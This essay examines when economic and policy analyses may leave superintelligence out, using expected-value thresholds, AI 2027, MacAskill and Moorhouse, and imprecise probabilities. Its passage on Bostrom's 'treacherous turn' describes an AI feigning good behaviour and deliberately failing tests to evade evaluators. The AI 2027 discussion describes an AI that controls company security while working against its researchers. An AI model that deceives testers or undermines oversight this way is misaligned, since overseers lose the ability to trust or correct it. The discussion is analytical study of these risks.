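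Leaving out the rapid scenario would barely change the overall growth forecast, which would fall from 2.5 to about 2.3 percent if we treat these medians as averages. It would hide much more about extreme outcomes. In 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work, and the Congressional Budget Office expects roughly the same share in 2050. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80 percent range for 2050 runs from 45.5 to 61 percent. A pension fund that depends on workers' contributions could cope with a small error in the growth forecast, but perhaps not with a workforce that had shrunk by a quarter. Some of the respondents who expected the most growth doubted that American output would still be a useful measure, because the United States might no longer exist.

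Readers can overlook a condition even when analysts have stated it. Narayanan and Kapoor stated theirs most clearly in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with their opponents from the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agree that if "strong AGI" comes into use within the next decade, the view of AI as normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful. By strong AGI they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. Their forecasts about jobs, safety and arms races would therefore mostly fail together, and a reader who thinks strong AGI could be in use within the decade should doubt all of them.

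Some readers may also want the condition to be true. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes this as the main reason the original essay is still popular, and its writer admits to sharing the wish.

### Two policies and a threshold

Dropping the condition can also reverse a decision. Suppose a government is handing its power grid and benefit payments over to AI. Under policy A, it dismisses the staff who could run these services by hand, which saves money. Under policy B, it keeps them. Without superintelligence, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, in whatever units the government uses. If a superintelligence appears that nobody can control, having no fallback turns an emergency into a disaster, and A is worth −100. Under B, the staff would prevent the disaster but not the emergency, so B is worth 0.

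A government that leaves out superintelligence will choose A. One that includes it has to average over both possibilities:

| Chance of superintelligence | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 3.8% | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 10% | −1 | 5.4 |
| 30% | −23 | 4.2 |

Policy A is better by 4 if superintelligence is not developed, and policy B is better by 100 if it is. The two policies therefore have equal expected value when the probability of superintelligence is 4 / (4 + 100), or about 3.8 percent. Leaving superintelligence out of the analysis leads the government to the wrong choice only if the probability is higher than that.

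In 2023 the British scenarios called superintelligence "possible, but not likely". That phrase fits both 3 percent and 30 percent, so a minister can't tell from it which side of the threshold they are on. A sceptic who wants to justify A has to be more than 96 percent sure that superintelligence will not arrive while the policy is in force. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to sceptics but knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter. He concludes that sceptics must accept that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also thinks their best arguments concern how fast and how far AI will change the world, not the direction of change. If so, those arguments are a better reason to leave superintelligence out of a two-year budget than out of plans for a power station that will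 run for forty years.

Very low probabilities are also hard to defend in practice. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. This miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. But anyone relying on a figure below 3.8 percent for superintelligence needs a good reason for it.

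The threshold depends as much on the stakes as on the policies. If superintelligence made A worth −10 instead of −100, the policies would be equal at about 29 percent, and many forecasters could reasonably leave superintelligence out.

### When leaving it out does no harm

If superintelligence would change the value of two policies by the same amount, it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose a town is choosing between two bus routes, worth 10 and 6, and superintelligence would reduce the value of each by 50. The first route is still better by 4, however likely superintelligence is. If superintelligence would instead make both routes worthless, the choice matters only in the world without it, so the town should plan for that world. In either case, an analyst can leave superintelligence out of the analysis even while thinking it likely.

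This works only for comparing the routes with each other. Suppose the town could instead hold a festival next summer, which is worth 5 whatever happens with AI. If superintelligence has probability p and would make the routes worthless, the better route is worth 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 5 once p passes 50 percent. Leaving superintelligence out still identifies the better route, but it may lead the town to run that route when the festival is worth more.

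Analysts can also go wrong by assuming transformative AI but leaving out how much else it would change. *the future will be weirder than that* criticises animal advocates who ask how transformative AI will affect factory farming. Its writer sees only two plausible futures, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence changes the world so radically that factory farming does not survive. On this view, a campaign aimed at farms that use transformative AI prepares for a world that won't exist. "Only two" seems too strong, because if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, farms could continue for many years alongside very capable AI. But the writer is right to ask whether a plan can consistently assume both transformative AI and factory farming.

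### Choices that cannot wait for better information

People who leave superintelligence out of an analysis often expect to add it once it looks closer. Whether it is safe to wait depends on whether they can undo what they do in the meantime.

Suppose the government that dismissed its staff could rehire them as soon as it saw superintelligence coming, making A worth −5 instead of −100. The threshold would then rise from 3.8 percent to 4 / (4 + 5), or 44 percent, so leaving superintelligence out is much safer when A can be reversed. But if training new staff takes three years and there is only one year of warning, A is worth −100 again. An analyst who plans to reconsider later therefore needs to estimate both how much warning there will be and how long the preparations will take.

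Some choices can't be reversed, no matter how much warning there is. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), anyone can copy them, and no government can recall the copies. Encouraging such releases may be sensible if AI never reaches superintelligence, but officials who change their minds in 2030 can only stop later releases.

The belief that superintelligence is coming also affects what people do now, even if it is never built. According to Asterisk, big AI companies say that by 2027 or 2028 they will have built superintelligence and handed AI research over to machines. A company that believes this has a reason to spend more than its current products could justify, and to cut corners if a rival seems close. An analyst who considers superintelligence impossible therefore still has to account for other people's belief in it when forecasting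 investment or relations between the United States and China.

### Why some problems cannot be left to a later superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence soon also leave something out. They include its arrival but ignore nearly everything that follows. They reason that a misaligned system will take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve those problems better than we could. They conclude that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for.

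In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue that this is a mistake. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimated that by the time AI could do as much research as people, the amount it could do would be growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They assume that decisions will speed up much less, because people still have to think, talk and vote.

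To show what this would be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only a day to decide.

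MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work is better left until later. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes human preferences, because both will probably come late. They still want a few people to study them.

Other problems may arise before superintelligence can help solve them. Someone might use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. They would then control a superintelligence built afterwards, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since an AI could take over more easily with help from people who already had some power.

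In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem does. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence would not necessarily speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in their posts.

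MacAskill and Moorhouse's most unusual example is an agreement between rivals who do not yet know which of them will win. The United States and China, for instance, could agree that whichever of them ends up controlling superintelligence will share. They say that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them. This holds if each extra share is worth less than the one before. For example, if value rises with the square root of resources, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. The rivals have to sign before either has won, because the winner would have nothing to gain by signing.

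The weak point is enforcement, because a winner powerful enough to take everything may also be powerful enough to ignore the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and suggest that AI might help. Unless there is a way to hold the winner to its word, this is the least convincing of their examples. The argument about seizures of power is stronger because it doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise.

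Starting early also risks locking in bad rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their list of challenges is incomplete and that most future technologies may be ones nobody has imagined. A space treaty that lasts 60 years would preserve the mistakes of people who wrote it before they understood the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly address this by proposing temporary rules, or rules that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun. They also favour preparations that would help with almost any problem, such as letting civil servants use the best AI systems.

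Greg Colbourn raised a more basic objection in an online discussion of Moorhouse and MacAskill's paper. He puts the chance that superintelligence would take over at about 90 percent, and argues that nobody has shown it can be aligned. In his view, the paper's other challenges hardly matter, and the only solution is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He complained that the paper never mentions a pause. Moorhouse conceded that perhaps he and MacAskill should have emphasised that option more.

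Moorhouse replied that we need not spend all our effort on preventing a disaster just because it would ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to the church would ruin a wedding, but couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn thought a better comparison was a couple about to be separated by a mission to Mars that half the engineers among their guests considered a death trap.

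Their disagreement is partly about how likely takeover is. Moorhouse compared someone who puts the chance at 60 percent with someone who puts it at 1 percent, and assumed that work on every problem is equally effective. Work on the other problems is useful only if there is no takeover, so the first person should value it 40/99, or about 0.4 times, as much as the second does. Colbourn substituted his own 90 percent and got about 0.1. On the same assumptions, someone at 60 percent should value work against takeover only one and a half times as much as work on the other problems, and someone at 90 percent should value it nine times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case therefore holds if the chance of takeover is high, but not if takeover is nearly certain.

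Colbourn also said that the whole paper assumes an intelligence explosion is inevitable. Moorhouse answered that the paper "assumes" an explosion only in the sense of being conditional on one. He and MacAskill think an explosion is more likely than not this century. A reader who thinks otherwise can discount their advice accordingly.

### What analysts gain by stopping short

An analysis that stops before superintelligence can make claims that people can later check. In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will know whether its economists or its AI experts predicted employment more accurately, and which group deserves more trust about 2050. Forecasts about superintelligence may be hard to score even afterwards. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the concept of AGI is so imprecise that people might not be able to tell whether somebody had built it, even after it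 happened. They think some of the effort spent on prediction will be wasted until people get better at measuring the present, including how quickly companies are adopting AI.

Leaving superintelligence out helps most when predicting effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a scenario of AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly got even the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded. If a forecaster this good could not foresee how people would respond to chatbots, his predictions of how they will respond to superintelligence deserve less trust than his predictions of what it will be able to do.

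Leaving superintelligence out also avoids false precision. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that we have neither kind of evidence for disasters caused by advanced AI, and that people's estimates of the risk often differ by orders of magnitude. The −100 in the example of the two policies has no better basis, but a minister who read it in an official report might take it for a measurement.

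Leaving superintelligence out also draws more attention to harms that have already happened. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests, but in real use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Researchers can find such a fault without a theory of superintelligence, but they have to look for it, and money spent on distant risks is not available for this work.

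These benefits justify leaving superintelligence out of many analyses, but they don't require every analysis to leave it out. One team can audit hospital software while another works out what a government should do if AI becomes more capable than its operators. Leaving superintelligence out does harm when someone uses the software audit to decide what the government should do.

### Drastic measures if AI turns out to be normal

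Narayanan and Kapoor warn about the opposite mistake. If governments take drastic measures because they assume superintelligence is coming, and AI turns out to be normal technology, the measures themselves will cause harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is "nonproliferation", or limiting the number of people and organisations with access to powerful AI. Governments might do this through export controls, licences for developers or a ban on publishing model weights. If superintelligence is coming, this seems attractive because officials can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. But it would also reduce competition and concentrate power. When many products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could find the flaws, since only the licensed companies'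 staff would have full access. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

They oppose using expected values for such decisions because they think nobody can supply the probabilities. But their argument fits the same calculation with the payoffs reversed. Suppose a drastic policy is worth −100 without superintelligence and 10 with it, and a mild policy is worth 0 and 6. At a 30 percent chance of superintelligence, the drastic policy has an expected value of −67 and the mild one 1.8. The drastic policy is better only if the chance is above 96 percent. A government that treated superintelligence as certain would still choose the drastic policy, making the same error as a government that left superintelligence out.

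These figures make drastic measures look very bad because all the large losses are in the normal world. Someone more worried about superintelligence might say that strict licensing is worth −10 without it and 40 with it, while open development is worth 5 without it and −30 with it. Licensing is then better if the probability of superintelligence is above 15 / (15 + 70), or about 18 percent. People who agree on that probability can still disagree about licensing because they expect different results from the policies.

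Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether licensing would help even if superintelligence were on its way. They note that many organisations already know how to build capable models and that the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would become harder to enforce. They argue that relying on restrictions would also draw attention away from defences that work regardless of who has the model, such as better security for infrastructure. If they are right, licensing is the worse choice whether or not superintelligence arrives, so the probability of its arrival doesn't matter. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that people can keep risks down by controlling AI systems without aligning them. A superintelligence might get past all the defences Narayanan and Kapoor favour, in which case limiting who can build one would be very valuable.

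Drastic advice based on a confident forecast can do harm if the forecast is wrong. When Geoffrey Hinton made his prediction about radiologists, he recommended that "people should stop training radiologists now". Prospect reports that nine years later the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than when he spoke. If medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would have been short of radiologists, who take many years to train. Hinton's forecast was about one profession, not superintelligence, but medical schools also had to decide whether to act on a confident forecast.

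Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "resilience", the capacity to absorb shocks. Most of their proposed measures, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, should help whatever happens to AI. Both teams behind the joint essay in Asterisk want independent auditors to test advanced systems and governments to watch for companies that improve AI very rapidly in secret. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems by itself. If a policy is better than the alternatives with or without superintelligence, governments can choose it without predicting whether superintelligence will arrive.

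The hardest choices involve measures that would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some of these, including open release of models, but advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. That is good advice for competition policy, but not for open release, because a government cannot take back published weights.

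Their argument is also only against what they see as overly aggressive AI safety laws, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work. It gives no reason to oppose laws on deepfakes or job losses, which deal with harms that AI is causing now.

### What an honest exclusion should state

Anyone who leaves superintelligence out should say so where readers will see it, and specifically enough that they can later tell whether the assumption failed. An actuary, for example, could write that the forecast assumes no AI system will far exceed the best experts in nearly every field before 2045, since "We assume steady progress" would be too vague to check.

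The actuary should then say how likely the assumption is to fail. A range is enough if it falls entirely on one side of the relevant threshold. Analysts who think such a figure would be meaningless can give the threshold instead. The government's advisers could write that they recommend policy A only if ministers put the chance of superintelligence below about 4 percent. This leaves the judgement to the ministers and makes clear that the recommendation depends on it. The advisers would need to estimate, at least roughly, what each policy would be worth with superintelligence.

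Finally, the analysis should list which conclusions depend on the assumption, because some usually do not. If superintelligence arrived in 2035, the actuary's estimate of contributions would be useless, and a recommendation to lend the fund's money for thirty years might be too, but a recommendation to tighten fraud controls would still be sound. The Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of comparison in its survey, which asked economists to predict the effects of six policies, first assuming the rapid scenario and then allowing for every possibility. In the rapid scenario, they expected support for retraining to add about 2.76 million people to the workforce, and 72 percent favoured it. They gave it a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

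## Whether unpredictability is a reason to stop speculating

An analyst who openly leaves superintelligence out of a pension forecast leaves the subject for someone else to study. Some people think nobody should study it. Their argument has two premises:

1. Nobody can predict anything useful about a world that contains superintelligence.
2. Speculation that cannot predict is idle at best, and at worst it misleads people.

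They conclude that people should stop speculating about such a world.

The argument's first premise is strong unpredictability. If only weak unpredictability is true, people can foresee something, and the argument fails as it stands. But people can foresee only general things, such as that a superintelligence will probably have a use for more energy, whereas most speculation contains dates, decisions and sequences of events. A defender can therefore argue that people should stop speculating in detail, which is much harder to dismiss.

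### "It is the Will of God"

Anders Sandberg, one of the thirteen commentators in the 1998 exchange, complained that many discussions of the singularity ended with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God". He was thinking mainly of people who picture the singularity as a transformation into something beyond human understanding. He considered this picture dangerous because it is so overwhelming that people come to see the singularity as destiny and feel helpless.

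Sandberg's comparison describes how the remark affects a conversation but doesn't show that the remark is false. If strong unpredictability were true, ending the discussion might be the right response.

Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody can know how present actions will affect it, so there is no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. This doesn't refute the claim that the future is unknowable, since an unwelcome conclusion can be true, but few people who make the claim accept the conclusion. A company contradicts itself, for example, if it says that nobody can foresee what superintelligence will do and also that the world will be safer if the company builds it before its rivals.

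Nielsen described another reason for giving up on prediction, which he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis". It holds that new technology will eventually achieve anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless. Nielsen answered that even if technology does go that far, people still have much to learn about what the limits are and how to reach them. Physicists long overlooked one such limit, that unknown quantum states can't be copied.

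Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people. He wrote that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting any analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge stopped short of that, replying that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He said that speculating was fun and that in a "soft take-off" (a slow transition to superhuman intelligence) it would be "a matter of life and death". In a later message, which Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list, Vinge admitted that he usually began by acknowledging he "shouldn't have any business doing so".

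Vinge did not explain why the speed of the transition matters. Presumably people in a slow transition would have time to act on what they had worked out. But if anything people do beforehand can affect the result, a fast transition is a reason to speculate sooner.

### Writing past the point of knowledge

Daniel Kokotajlo intended his 2021 scenario to continue to AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he recalled when introducing *AI 2027*. Four years later, he and his co-authors continued past 2026, although they were still highly uncertain.

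The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 "an impossible task". It compares this to predicting how a third world war would go, except that superhuman AI is even less like anything in the past. It still considers the attempt worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to work through possible wars over Taiwan.

AI 2027 marks two places in its story where confidence drops. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the 2027 part, AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, so misjudging what AI can do also means misjudging how fast everything else happens. During that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at every task. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from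 about ten weeks to five years.

*AI 2027* becomes less confident again when its scenario reaches October 2027 and it has to choose a strategy for AI systems that are more capable than the best people in most fields. It compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and so accepts Vinge's principle. It could have said only that the AI would find some way to win, which is the kind of prediction that Vingean uncertainty supports. The team decided that this would lose much of the project's value, because having to say what happens next made them notice questions they had not considered.

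One such question in the story is who guards the company's computers. The company puts its newest AI in charge of cybersecurity, a natural choice because nothing else is as good at hacking. By the time researchers begin to suspect that this AI is working against them, it already runs the company's defences. A writer who claimed only that "the AI would gain control" would have had no reason to consider who ran them.

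*AI 2027* also says that concrete predictions allow people to judge later who was right. This is a good defence of the chapters on 2025 and 2026, some of which the team has already graded, but a weaker one of the chapters on superhuman strategy, which nobody can grade yet. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, says in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team did not expect to be as lucky as Kokotajlo was in 2021.

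### How a detailed story misleads

Every added detail makes a story less probable. If a scenario consists of ten events, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Yet readers often find a detailed story more likely, because details make it easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too.

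Readers of *AI 2027* mistook its most likely year for a confident prediction. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that it did not know when anyone would build AGI. When *AI 2027* was published, the team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and no other year more than 12 percent, 2027 is the best single guess, but it has an 85 percent chance of being wrong.

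The choice of scenarios can also mislead. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, left out of its AI scenarios any future in which powerful models with public weights exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did this to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought such a future unlikely. That is a reasonable way to plan for trouble, but anyone who treats the set as a sample of likely futures will overestimate the danger of publishing weights.

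In 1998 Yudkowsky complained that writers add details without noticing. When people imagine a superhuman future, they change one thing about the present and leave the rest as it is. But the things they leave unchanged also have causes, such as the limits of human intelligence, and a superintelligence might remove those causes.

These are reasons to write several stories that differ in important ways, to give probabilities, and to mark which parts are guesses. The AI Futures Project did some of this. It wrote a second ending in which people stay in control, and according to its *About Us* page, it offered $100 for any error a reader found and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Ending speculation altogether would not necessarily protect readers. They would still have some picture of the future, perhaps from films, and nobody would mark which parts were guesses.

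### Sceptical theists and the treacherous turn

People who say that a greater mind is beyond our understanding may undermine their own views as well as their opponents'. Danaher (2015) makes this case in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* by comparing arguments about AI with a much older argument about God.

Many philosophers have held that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. William Rowe imagined a deer dying in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that its suffering does not seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and that this is evidence that no such God exists. "Sceptical theists" reject the step from "does not seem" to "probably isn't". They say that people know only some of the goods and evils there are, and have no reason to think these are a representative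 sample, so God may have reasons that we cannot grasp.

Critics of sceptical theism reply that its scepticism extends to other questions. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Most people would help at once, but a sceptical theist seems bound to wonder whether the suffering serves some unknown good. The scepticism may also weaken the case for God, since arguments for God's existence depend on claims about what God would or would not do. Sceptical theists have answers to these objections, and Danaher does not say who is right.

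He finds a similar argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics of Bostrom's warnings had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied that the AI might make a "treacherous turn". An AI with hostile goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak and to reveal those goals only when nobody could stop it, so testers could learn nothing from its good behaviour. It might even fail some tests on purpose to seem less capable.

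Danaher thinks Bostrom's idea can lead to two opposite conclusions. The first is that the idea is absurd, since by the same reasoning IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already have been a superintelligence biding its time. Engineers have relied on tests with reasonable success, and refusing to learn from them resembles David Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises are evidence about tomorrow's. The second is that Bostrom is right and should be far more alarmed. People should then shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive them. Even the benefits of AI would be no comfort, because they might be part of a long plan. Danaher does not choose between these conclusions, but asks how likely a danger has to be before it should count in the debate.

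Probabilities provide a partial answer. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI has hostile goals, that a harmless AI always passes the test, and that a hostile one passes with probability *q*. After the AI passes, the chance that it is hostile is

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

If hostile systems pass the test one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability that a system is hostile from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent, which is very reassuring. If they always pass, the probability stays at 20 percent.

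An AI's ability to deceive its testers therefore removes their grounds for reassurance without giving them new grounds for alarm, so the 20 percent needs some other basis. Someone who says humans cannot judge a superintelligence's reasons has no way to obtain that figure, and so cannot claim either that a superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone or that it will be kind. Bostrom can instead argue that deception would help with many different goals, which is an ordinary inference about means and ends. But he then accepts that people can reason about what a superintelligence would do, and his critics may do the same.

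The formula also makes Watson less puzzling. Nobody had evidence that Watson could recognise a test, let alone plan around one, so *q* was small. The models of 2026 often reason about whether they are being tested, so *q* may be larger for them.

### When no single probability is justified

The 20 percent in that example was arbitrary. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on how to do good under deep uncertainty, thinks every such figure is arbitrary on the largest questions, and that this leaves some people with no grounds for ranking their options.

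*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, are "clueless" about which action is better. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, they need a reason to expect that its total consequences will be better. They have no such reason if they understand those consequences too coarsely. DiGiovanni argues that everyone does, because many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone and people can describe the others only vaguely.

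This depends on the idea that a rational person's belief need not be a single number. *Should you go with your best guess?* illustrates the difficulty of choosing a single number with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. We know only that the factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. How likely is it that the next cube's side will be half a metre or less? If we spread the chances evenly over lengths, the answer is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if we spread the chances evenly over areas, the answer is 1/4. For volumes it is 1/8. Nothing we know about the factory favours one of these answers.

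A person with "imprecise probabilities" holds a set of probabilities instead of one. This differs from being unsure which probability is correct, because on this view the evidence does not single one out. Under a rule called maximality, the person prefers one action to another only if its expected value is higher for every probability in the set. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to keep its staff, the better policy changed when the chance of superintelligence passed 3.8 percent. Ministers whose set ran from 1 to 30 percent would have no grounds for preferring either policy. If it ran from 5 to 30 percent, they should keep the staff.

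The essay applies this to pausing AI development. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. But it might also come too early, when AI is still too unlike the dangerous systems for the research to be useful, or let reckless developers catch up with careful ones. Suppose someone has thought hard about this and still can't say whether a pause would make a catastrophe more or less likely. They then learn that an open letter in favour of a pause has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. If they had thought a pause exactly as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, even this weak evidence should tip them towards a pause, but if their beliefs are imprecise, they may remain as undecided as before. For the same reason, a little more research about superintelligence may not help anyone decide.

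Gregory Lewis objects that people who give precise forecasts on difficult geopolitical questions do better than chance, so similar judgement about superintelligence should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that this record is weak evidence about civilisation after superintelligence, when unfamiliar causes may be at work. He is right, but the dispute is over whether weak evidence is enough to rank two options.

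Others, such as Nate Soares, object that people have to act whatever they believe, and so must turn their uncertainty into a choice. DiGiovanni says that having to choose does not give people a reason to choose one thing over another, and that they can decide on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

William MacAskill replies that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out on average, leaving the effects that people can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. Each new effect that people discover should also change what they expect of the effects they haven't discovered. A reader, Robi Rahman, thought this was good news because people could use the discoveries to correct their estimates. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries support corrections in several directions, with no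 clear way to combine them.

Richard Ngo raises what seems to be the most serious difficulty, which is that people are unaware of many things in ordinary decisions too, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni says the difference is one of degree, and that people become clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in what they don't know. This test is sensible, but it is hard to say exactly when a decision fails it. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that unknown possibilities could overturn our conclusions, but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of with everyone's total welfare.

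Even if DiGiovanni is right, the argument applies only to people trying to weigh consequences across the whole future. A health minister who wants hospitals to have electricity for the next ten years has a much narrower aim. *Should you go with your best guess?* points out that maximality still rules out wandering blindly into the road, because the pavement is safer under every plausible set of probabilities. The minister may find that some precautions against a superintelligence are also better under every plausible set.

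DiGiovanni does not recommend that people stop thinking about the subject. He suggests, among other things, testing forecasting methods in fields where people often discover something that reverses their conclusions. The methods that perform best there would then be tried on a world after superintelligence.

### What speculation can be for

Speculation can be useful even when it lacks predictive power, because forecasting is not its only purpose. It can also help people find warning signs, test plans and expose contradictions, and these uses need different amounts of foresight.

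| Use | If weak unpredictability is true | If strong unpredictability is true |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Possible, but with wide ranges and little detail after superintelligence arrives | Possible only up to its arrival |
| Finding warning signs | Signs that it is coming, and some signs of what will follow | Only signs that it is coming |
| Testing plans | Plans for before and after its arrival | Only what a plan does before its arrival |
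| Exposing contradictions | Possible | Possible |

Vinge gave a good example of how to find a warning sign. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity never happened, and invented a law for the analyst to cite. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software can grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold increase in power would then bring only six times the gain of a tenfold increase. Large software projects would keep failing because they were too complex.

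Vinge then asked what people would see if they were not heading for that future. He suggested watching how engineers built their most powerful systems, which people could do without knowing anything about the world after superintelligence. Software failures alone would reveal little, since some projects would fail either way. If engineers continued to specify every step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to methods more like biology, whose results they could not fully determine, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. The AI Futures Project quotes OpenAI's remark that making its models is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming.

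To test plans, the AI Futures Project runs a four-hour game in which 8 to 14 people play governments, companies and other parties in an AI race. It had run the game more than 30 times before *AI 2027* appeared. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels to the group "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Every game includes cyberattacks, most end with superintelligence, and a few end in a world war. These results don't show how often such events would really happen, because the group designed the game and chose its starting position.

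A story or a game can still reveal a gap in a plan. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so British officials never see the powerful models it uses internally. Anyone can check a real agreement for the same gap without predicting what a superintelligence would do. By contrast, testing whether a plan would keep a superintelligence under control requires some idea of how it would behave. If strong unpredictability were true, there would be no reason to take a story in which the plan fails more seriously than one in which it succeeds.

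In the 1998 exchange, Mitchell Porter suggested comparing stories systematically by listing the assumptions on which they differ and making a table of every possible combination, so that people could see which futures nobody had yet described. The Centre for Future Generations later did something similar with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. Its researchers looked for pairs and triplets of incompatible answers and discarded the futures that contained them.

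For example, unless there was an international agreement on AI safety, they ruled out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the United States is less than a year ahead of China. If the leading developer is American, these two conditions contradict each other, and no discovery about superintelligence could change that. If the leading developer is Chinese, both can be true, so ruling out these futures depends on an assumption about which country is ahead.

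They also ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments before AI can greatly speed up AI research, because they thought AI would not be urgent enough for national security until then. This political judgement removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments might well start such a race because they expected AI to reach that point. The researchers knew people would disagree about what was plausible, and asked outside experts to look for futures they had wrongly left out.
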